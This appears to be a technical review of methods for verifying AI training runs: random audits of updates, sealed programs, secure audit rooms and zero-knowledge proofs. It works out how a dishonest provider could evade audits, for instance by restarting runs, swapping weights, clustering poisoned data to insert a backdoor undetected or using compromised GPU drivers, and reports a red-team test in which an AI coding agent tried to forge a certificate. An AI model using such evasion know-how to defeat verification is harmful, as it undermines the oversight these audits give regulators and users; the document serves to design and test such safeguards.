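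Besides secure hashes and signatures, the proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that challenges are fresh, so the trigger selects each update independently of everything before it. This assumption includes a rule that the verifier registers one attempt per nonce and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

The second is that the sealed program keeps the provider from altering the weights between updates. The verifier can recognize the published version of this program from a signature. Without this program, a provider could wait until one update ended, swap in different weights with the same sketch, and start the next update from those. Each update would be correct on its own, so replaying them would not reveal the swap, even at an audit rate of 100%.

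### Whether a cheat needs a hundred attempts

Liu and Sharma argue that a provider can't repeat a dishonest run until the trigger misses every false update. The sealed program generates a new random nonce for each run, and with p = 1% they expect a cheat to need 1/0.01 = 100 complete training runs, which nobody could afford.

The second reason is mistaken because one hundred is the average number of updates it takes for the trigger to select one, whereas a cheating provider needs the trigger to select none of its m false updates. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99ᵐ, so the provider needs 1/0.99ᵐ attempts on average. The last column of the table below gives the total number of false updates the provider computes if they all come first in the run and it restarts as soon as the trigger selects one.

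| False updates in the run | Chance that one attempt escapes | Average attempts | False updates computed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 173 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 20 | 1,900 |
| 458 | 1.0% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

A provider needs a hundred attempts only if it falsifies about 458 updates. Most of those attempts end early, so it doesn't have to complete a hundred runs. In a run of 100,000 updates, 9,900 extra updates add about a tenth to the computation. With 100 false updates, the extra work is hardly noticeable.

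If the false updates come later in the run, the provider has to return to the point just before them. It could do that by saving a copy of the whole machine, including the sealed program and its current key, and restoring it after each unlucky draw. This would also restore the old key, so the one-time keys wouldn't prevent it.

For small amounts of cheating, then, the protection comes from the verifier's register, not from the cost of training. On the leaderboard, the provider sends its records to the server during the run and can't replace a record undetected once it has arrived. Liu and Sharma mention that providers could store the certificate on their own disks and submit it later. The certificate would still be valid, but the verifier couldn't tell how many earlier attempts the provider had thrown away.

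A nonce from the sealed program doesn't solve this either, since every restart gets a new nonce. The verifier should issue the nonce and keep a visible record of the runs the provider abandoned.

### Measured cost and detection

The experiments used language models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights, and the sealed program replayed 1% of updates. With the system, the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The system avoids the much larger slowdown of Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible training because each replay runs on the same hardware as the original update.

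Replaying 1% of updates adds about 1% to the computation. Most of the extra time goes into copying the optimizer state and writing the certificate. The figures come from short runs of 100 million tokens each, spread over two GPUs. These GPUs already spend part of their time exchanging data, so much of the copying can happen while they wait. On a single busy GPU, the share of its theoretical speed that training achieved fell by less than three percentage points.

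The system didn't affect training. In a short test with a 100-million-weight model, the error was identical at every step with and without it.

To test detection, Liu and Sharma replaced declared text with undeclared text, added text, or left some out. When the verifier checked 1% of updates, it rejected almost every run in which the amount of altered data was large enough for effective poisoning according to earlier research. The measured detection rates closely matched the predicted ones. The memorization test of Choi and colleagues did worse overall, and it couldn't reliably detect added data.

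But these attacks spread the altered data evenly over the run, which makes them as easy to catch as possible. Liu and Sharma cite research that found poisoning takes a nearly constant number of examples, regardless of model size. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents, one in each of 250 updates, a 1% audit exposes the attack 92% of the time. The chance falls to 22% with ten documents in each of 25 updates, and to 1% if one large batch holds them all. A backdoor may work less well if the model sees all the examples at once early in training, but the attacker can choose the timing.

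The nearest earlier design is by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, who proposed random audits for decentralized training in 2026. Liu and Sharma compared their own system with a version of this design that moves the full training state off the GPU and then challenges randomly selected updates. On a 100-million-weight model and a single A100 GPU, their sketch-based system added far less time per update. But they call the version they compared against naive, so a more carefully optimized one might do better.

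They also attacked the sketch itself. Random changes to the weights of a model with 100 million weights almost always changed the sketch, and those that didn't had practically no effect on the model's output. In a harder test, an optimizer searched for weights that would keep the model's answers on one set of short texts, change its answers on another, and leave the sketch unchanged. The sketch revealed every result, even when the optimizer was limited to weight changes meant to be undetectable.

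In exact arithmetic, that last version of the attack would leave the sketch unchanged, so the detections presumably came from rounding errors. An attacker who calculated with more digits might avoid some of these detections. Changes computed this way also tend to affect nearly every weight, so checking the randomly chosen weight in a replay would have caught them too. A more informative test would limit the change to a few weights in each row.

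### How far to trust the sealed program

Almost every guarantee depends on a program that runs on the provider's computer, where the provider can study its code indefinitely. In the working system, Liu and Sharma protect the program with white-box cryptography, which scrambles it so that someone who has the complete code still can't easily find the secret key.

The sealed program also runs in the same Python interpreter as the provider's training code, because it has to handle the same data in memory, so the provider's code could try to replace a function the program relies on. To prevent this, the program checks fingerprints of its functions at every call, works with private copies of their settings, and refuses to run functions containing certain risky commands. Liu and Sharma call this a best-effort measure against easy attacks.

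A provider might also tamper with the program's environment rather than the program itself. The program sends each replay to a GPU through drivers that the provider installed. In principle, a modified driver could detect a replay and return the committed result without doing the calculation.

To test the protection, Liu and Sharma gave the packaged program to an AI coding agent running on the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model that behaved normally but had trained on undeclared data. The agent worked for eight hours without success. They point out that this was not a professional security audit, and one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a company with experienced engineers and several months could do. Nobody outside the project appears to have published an attack or a replication.

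Protected hardware is an alternative to scrambled software. Xia and colleagues describe AFTUNE, a 2026 system by Jin and colleagues that checks a sample of fine-tuning steps using an enclave, a part of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or change. An enclave is harder to copy and rewind than a program, but the verifier has to trust the chipmaker, as in Shavit's proposal.

The formal version of *Training Witnesses* instead uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof that the output is correct. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the program's private inputs. The provider can't tamper with the steps the proof covers, and the verifier no longer has to trust scrambled code for those steps.

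This doesn't keep the trigger secret, however. A zero-knowledge virtual machine hides the inputs from the verifier, but whoever runs the machine can see them, so if the provider runs it, the provider knows the key. The soundness proof assumes fresh challenges but does not specify their source in this case. The verifier would have to hold the key or add a later public value, and the system would then lose the advantage of deciding each update without outside help.

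## Checking a selected checkpoint without revealing it

In most of the audits described so far, the provider gives the verifier complete checkpoints and the training data between them. A company may agree to this for a client who is buying the model anyway, but is unlikely to for a regulator or a rival government. *Training Witnesses* keeps the checkpoints on the provider's machine, but the verifier must trust a sealed program that the provider can study. Researchers have proposed two other ways to check a selected segment privately. The parties can replay it in a facility that reveals only an agreed result, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof that it computed the segment correctly.

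### How much an opened checkpoint gives away

An audit that opens checkpoints usually gives the verifier at least one from late in the run. If each epoch's checkpoint is selected with probability p, about (1 − p)/p epochs follow the last selected one on average. With 1,000 epochs and p = 1%, that is 99 epochs, so the last checkpoint the verifier sees is typically from about 90% of the way through training. At p = 26%, about three epochs follow it.

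Shavit notes that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as the computation grows, so a checkpoint taken 90% of the way through a run may be only slightly worse than the final model. The checkpoint also contains the optimizer's averages, so a dishonest verifier could finish the training with a tenth of the original computation. It would need its own training data, because it sees only about 1% of the batches in a 1% audit.

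A stricter audit therefore catches more cheating but reveals a more complete model. Exempting the last epochs would protect the model, but the provider could then falsify them, for instance to insert a backdoor just before delivery.

The batches can be as sensitive as the weights. They may contain medical records or licensed text, and they reveal the provider's data mixture to competitors.

### What the commitments and trigger outcomes reveal

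If every commitment contains a fresh secret salt, the published hashes reveal nothing useful about the checkpoints. The trigger values reveal nothing more, because anyone with the key can calculate them from the hashes. Opening one checkpoint discloses only that checkpoint's salt. A provider that generates all its salts from one master secret must not reveal that secret during the audit, or the verifier could test guesses about every other checkpoint.

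*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) assumes commitments that hide their content, but suggests publishing unsalted hashes of the data and weights as a practical way to make them. Someone with an exact copy of a training item could hash it and look for a match among the published hashes.

Unsalted trigger outcomes can also confirm a guess about a run's exact states, even if the provider keeps the hashes private. Someone with the key and such a guess can calculate which epochs the provider should disclose. At p = 1%, two unrelated runs of 1,000 epochs have about a 1 in 500 million chance of selecting exactly the same epochs, so a match would practically confirm the guess.

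Salts can't hide the date on which the provider published each commitment. These dates show how long the training run took and when it paused, which may interest a competitor.

### Replaying on a neutral cluster

Shavit proposes replaying parts of the provider's training transcript on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The verifier receives only a hash of the transcript. The provider may also not want to reveal its source code, so any check of the code would need similar protection.

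Such a cluster can be much smaller than the one that trained the model. If the audit selects 1% of the segments, a cluster with a hundredth of the computing power can replay them in the time the original run took. It still needs enough memory for the training state. For a model with 70 billion weights, the training state takes up 980 gigabytes, which requires at least thirteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

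A facility that both sides trust is hard to find. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that a third party would need access to trade secrets, a deep understanding of training and strong security, and that often no suitable party exists. With a neutral cluster, both sides must trust machines instead of an organization. The provider must believe that the machines leak nothing, and the verifier must believe that they run the agreed test.

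Two rival governments are unlikely to agree on such machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in its 2026 working paper that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. MIRI therefore proposes a design in which each side trusts only its own computer.

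### A secure environment with an agreed output

In MIRI's design, devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic. The verifier keeps the signed hashes and the provider keeps the data. An audit then takes place in an isolated room at the provider's site:

1. The verifier sends the hashes of a random subset through a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The provider supplies the data that match those hashes.
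3. At least three computers receive the same data. The provider trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last, and they come from different suppliers.
4. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the recorded computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
5. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short answer leaves the room in a format that the parties fixed beforehand.

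If the computers find no problem, the answer may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. If they find a problem, the answer can list the hashes of the suspicious data. The audit fails if data are missing or don't match their hash. A computation that gives a different result leads to an investigation, because the cause may be a technical fault.

The paper's worked example is a request to a trained language model. Capturing the traffic of a training run would require much faster network devices or a secure perimeter around the whole cluster. An audit of declared checkpoints doesn't need the network devices, because the provider has already committed to the checkpoints. The audit could use the same room, with the two checkpoints, their salts and the batches of each selected segment as inputs.

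The provider mainly worries that the verifier's computer might leak secrets along with the answer. The design therefore sends every answer through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the provider sees exactly what the verifier receives. A device under the provider's control also converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and changes its timing, to remove messages hidden in the signal's physical form. A second splitter returns the result to the verifier's computer, which checks that the provider hasn't altered the answer.

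Even then, the verifier's computer can be programmed to leak one bit by giving a wrong result, because the disagreement blocks the answer and both sides notice. Stealing billions of weights this way would take far too many faults, but a single bit could reveal whether the provider used a particular data set. MIRI suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

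### Using fast chips that nobody trusts

Replaying a large model requires GPUs, which are too complex for either side to inspect fully. In MIRI's design, a small trusted computer therefore controls the GPUs. It sends them the inputs but not the claimed result, so a compromised GPU can't simply copy that result. It then compares their output with the claim.

For checkpoints, this protects against arbitrary fake weights but less well against simple falsifications. Suppose the provider skipped a segment and committed to the unchanged weights. A compromised GPU rerunning the segment could detect a secret mark in the batches and return the starting weights without training. The verifier should therefore choose the GPUs itself or repeat the segment on several different types.

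Using different computers brings back the problem of rounding. If each applies a tolerance, a borderline segment may pass on one and fail on another, and the disagreement blocks the answer. MIRI would have each computer reproduce the order in which the provider's chips added numbers, which requires the provider to record its hardware, software versions, batch sizes, and how it divided the work among chips.

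CIVET, an arms control system described by MIRI, is a limited precedent. It analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads on simple hardware and shows inspectors only whether a warhead passed. Replaying part of a training run is far more complicated, and nobody has built the working paper's complete system. Its target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The paper leaves open how to install and power the secure room safely.

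The room could be as small as three server racks, so the provider can guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

### What a zero-knowledge proof states

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the statement itself. If the trigger selects epoch 42, the provider would prove this:

```
public    c₄₁ and c₄₂, the root of the data set's Merkle tree, the settings
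private   state₄₁ and state₄₂, their salts, the batches
claim     the states and salts match c₄₁ and c₄₂,
          the batches belong to the data set, and
          training on them turns state₄₁ into state₄₂
```

The verifier checks the proof against the public values without seeing the private ones. Most systems for AI use a type of proof called a zk-SNARK, which the provider can create without exchanging messages with the verifier. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation it covers, so checking it takes the verifier much less work than replaying the computation.

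To create the proof, the provider translates the computation into equations between whole numbers, called constraints. Take the division of a by c, rounded to the nearest whole number b. The system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expresses this as

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39. The correct answer b = 3 gives r = 9, which is allowed because it is below 10. A claim of 4 would require r = −1, and a claim of 2 would require r = 19, so no proof exists for either. A training step involves an enormous number of such operations, and the provider's work grows with the number of constraints.

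### ZKAudit

In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, an early system for proving complete training steps on practical image classifiers. The provider commits to its data and proves every training step in turn, from random starting weights or a public model to a committed final model. A user can then request a test on the hidden data and weights, such as whether the data include a copyrighted work. The provider returns the result with a proof that it ran the test on the committed data and weights.

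The tests used a simple recommender system and several versions of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier with a few million weights. For a version that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, proving one training step on a single image took this long:

| Smallest step between two numbers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4,096 | 47.5 s | 10.0 ms |
| 1/8,192 | 87.8 s | 9.9 ms |
| 1/16,384 | 167.0 s | 9.9 ms |
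| 1/32,768 | 328.3 s | 9.8 ms |

Each extra binary digit of precision nearly doubles the proving time. Even at the lowest precision, one pass over 50,000 images would take about 27 days at this rate. The cheapest complete audits cost $10 for the recommender and $108 for an image classifier.

ZKAudit hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture. It also requires the provider to train in fixed-point arithmetic, while GPUs normally use floating point. A provider that trained in floating point couldn't prove its run afterwards, because the proof would describe a slightly different calculation.

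A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't protect a secret contained in the requested answer. If a user could ask unlimited questions about the weights, the answers would eventually reveal the weights. The provider therefore has to agree to each test, as it does when tests are run in a secure room.

Later work has tried to extend such proofs to long runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs of many training steps more efficiently. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a provider can instead prove only that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs that the auditor chose. The amount of computation then doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the proof doesn't show how the provider obtained the weights, so someone who had stolen the model could produce the same proof.

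### Proving the arithmetic that the GPUs performed

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The design combines random sampling with proofs about ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

Before training, the provider commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of one training step. The description lists every operation, the precision of the numbers and the order of additions. The auditor commits to a secret key and picks some data items at random. The provider then proves one complete training step on those items. This first proof shows that the description matches a computation the provider can carry out.

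During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the provider publishes the hashes in a chain. A separate device hashes the traffic between the servers, which gives the auditor evidence that the computation took place. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last value of the chain and reveals its key. A pseudorandom function using that key then selects steps, layers within those steps, and individual numbers within those layers.

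This selection depends only on the key, so a provider that learned the key early would know every selected position in advance. With a trigger computed from the weights, the provider would still have to compute each state before it could tell whether that state was selected.

For a selected step, the provider loads the old weights and repeats the calculation on its GPUs. A zero-knowledge virtual machine then checks that the numbers match the published hashes and that the selected results follow from their inputs, without repeating the whole step. It checks a multiplication or addition by splitting each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits and verifying the rounding with whole-number constraints. The proof therefore covers the calculation the GPU performed, and the provider doesn't have to train in a special number format. The auditor sees the length of the run and can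 infer the number of layers and the rough size of the model, but the rest of the architecture stays private.

Most of the saving comes from checking only some of the individual numbers. One matrix multiplication in the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model produces about 34 million results, and the machine checks 4,605 of them. If at least 1% of the results are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% are false, the check has a 37% chance of finding one. The proof therefore shows that a step is mostly correct, while a replay compares all the weights.

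### Measurements and estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured some of the costs for the provider, but nobody has yet produced the kind of proof their design needs. The main figures rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable slows it by 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 chips |
| Hashing the intermediate results slows it by 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate for an improved program |
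| Proving one training step of Llama 3.1 takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs $14,000 | Estimate |
| All proofs for a $100 million run cost $326,000 | Estimate for an assumed mixture of checks |
| A usable prototype could be ready in about 36 months | Forecast that depends on 13 unsolved problems |

The slowdown grew with the length of the texts in a batch but was far below the fivefold slowdown that Donaghy and colleagues measured for their method, which gives the same result on many types of hardware. The method here only needs to give repeatable results on the provider's own cluster. The measured cluster also divided the model in a simple way. Large runs often split single layers among the GPUs of a server, and the existing settings that make this repeatable reduce communication speed by at least 64%.

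The seven-hour estimate assumes 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150, and a proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. It also treats each sum as a sequence of single additions, although Badash and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips add products in groups. Each type of chip would need its own set of constraints.

The calculation also uses a batch of only 2,048 tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token implies that training on such a batch takes a few seconds on one H100. The proof would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, more than a million times as long. In a real training step at this scale, each weight's gradient is a sum over millions of tokens, so proving a complete step could take much longer.

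The total of $326,000 assumes that the auditor requests only ten proofs of a full step. The other 10,600 proofs each cover a small part of a step, often a single operation out of thousands. The security analysis, however, assumes 1,000 audited steps, which would almost always detect false computation in 1% of the steps. Proving all 1,000 in full would cost about $14 million. With only ten full proofs, the chance of selecting at least one of those false steps is 9.6%. The smaller proofs would help detect steps that are false throughout, but would rarely detect a change to one operation.

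Keeping the weights of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, but checking the optimizer's updates also requires its two averages, which at 32 bits each would bring the total to about 405 terabytes. If the auditor selects steps from the whole run at the end, the provider has to store every state or recreate it exactly from an earlier checkpoint. Alternatively, the auditor can use a new secret key for each stretch of training and select steps before the provider deletes their states.

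Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the riskiest milestone is proving the backward pass, in which the provider calculates the gradients. They aim to do this first for a language model with at least a million weights. They cite VeriLoRA, which proved a fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, but it used fixed-point arithmetic, and the step changed only a small part added to the model. No one has yet demonstrated a proof of a full training step in the GPU's own arithmetic.

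### Choosing between a secure room and a proof

The two approaches give the verifier a similar answer but require different kinds of trust.

| | Opened checkpoints | Secure room | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the checkpoint | The verifier | Computers in the room | Only the provider |
| What the verifier relies on | Its own hardware | Its own computer in the room, inspections | Cryptography and a public checking program |
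| What could expose the provider's secrets | A dishonest verifier | A hidden channel out of the room | A flaw in the proof system, or missing salts |
| Computation for a selected segment | One replay | At least three replays | Possibly a million times the original training |
| State of development in 2026 | Tested on real models | Working draft | Partial measurements and cost estimates |

A secure room suits parties that can inspect each other's buildings, such as two governments with a treaty. Ordinary software in the room can check compliance with almost any rule, including rules devised after the run. A company that wants to convince the public can't invite everyone into one, but it could publish a proof that anyone can check on a laptop.

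Zero-knowledge proofs are also easier to combine with strict secrecy, because the verifier's devices never handle the data. MIRI therefore proposes starting with secure rooms and replacing them with zero-knowledge proofs if these become practical.

Hardware errors complicate both exact replay and proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 has at least about 100 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. If 120 errors fall at random into 1,000 segments, an audit of ten segments has a 70% chance of including at least one. An honest provider would then fail an exact replay, and its proof would fail if it covered the affected numbers. The parties need a rule for such cases that doesn't let a cheating provider blame every false segment on its chips.

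### Why private audits still need an unpredictable selection

Private checks need an unpredictable selection as much as open ones do, because a provider that knew in advance which segments would be selected could supply valid proofs for those and falsify the rest.

Selection also determines whether a private audit is practical. With p = 1%, three computers in a secure room together do about 3% of the original training computation, compared with 300% if they repeated the whole run. Sampling is necessary for proofs because checking every number in one step of Llama 3.1 would take about 170 years on 1,024 GPUs under the assumptions above.

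The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments the verifier wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the length of the run. MIRI calculates that if 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the items are false. A larger run divided into more segments of the same size therefore doesn't need more checks for the same percentage, although 0.1% of a larger run is more computation.

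When the provider proves only some of the numbers in a selected step, the chance of catching a false result is the chance of selecting its step multiplied by the chance of then checking a false number. Suppose p = 1% and the provider falsifies 0.01% of the results in one matrix multiplication. The audit has a 1% chance of selecting that step and, if it does, a 37% chance of checking a false number, so it catches the falsification only 0.37% of the time.

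The parties can raise p more freely in a secure room, because selecting another segment no longer gives the verifier another copy of the model. At p = 26%, three computers would together do computation equal to about 78% of the original training run, which is expensive but possible. At the estimated price, $1 million would pay for proofs of about 70 full steps. If 1% of the steps were false, the audit would find a false one only about half the time, even if each proof covered its whole step and exposed any error in it.
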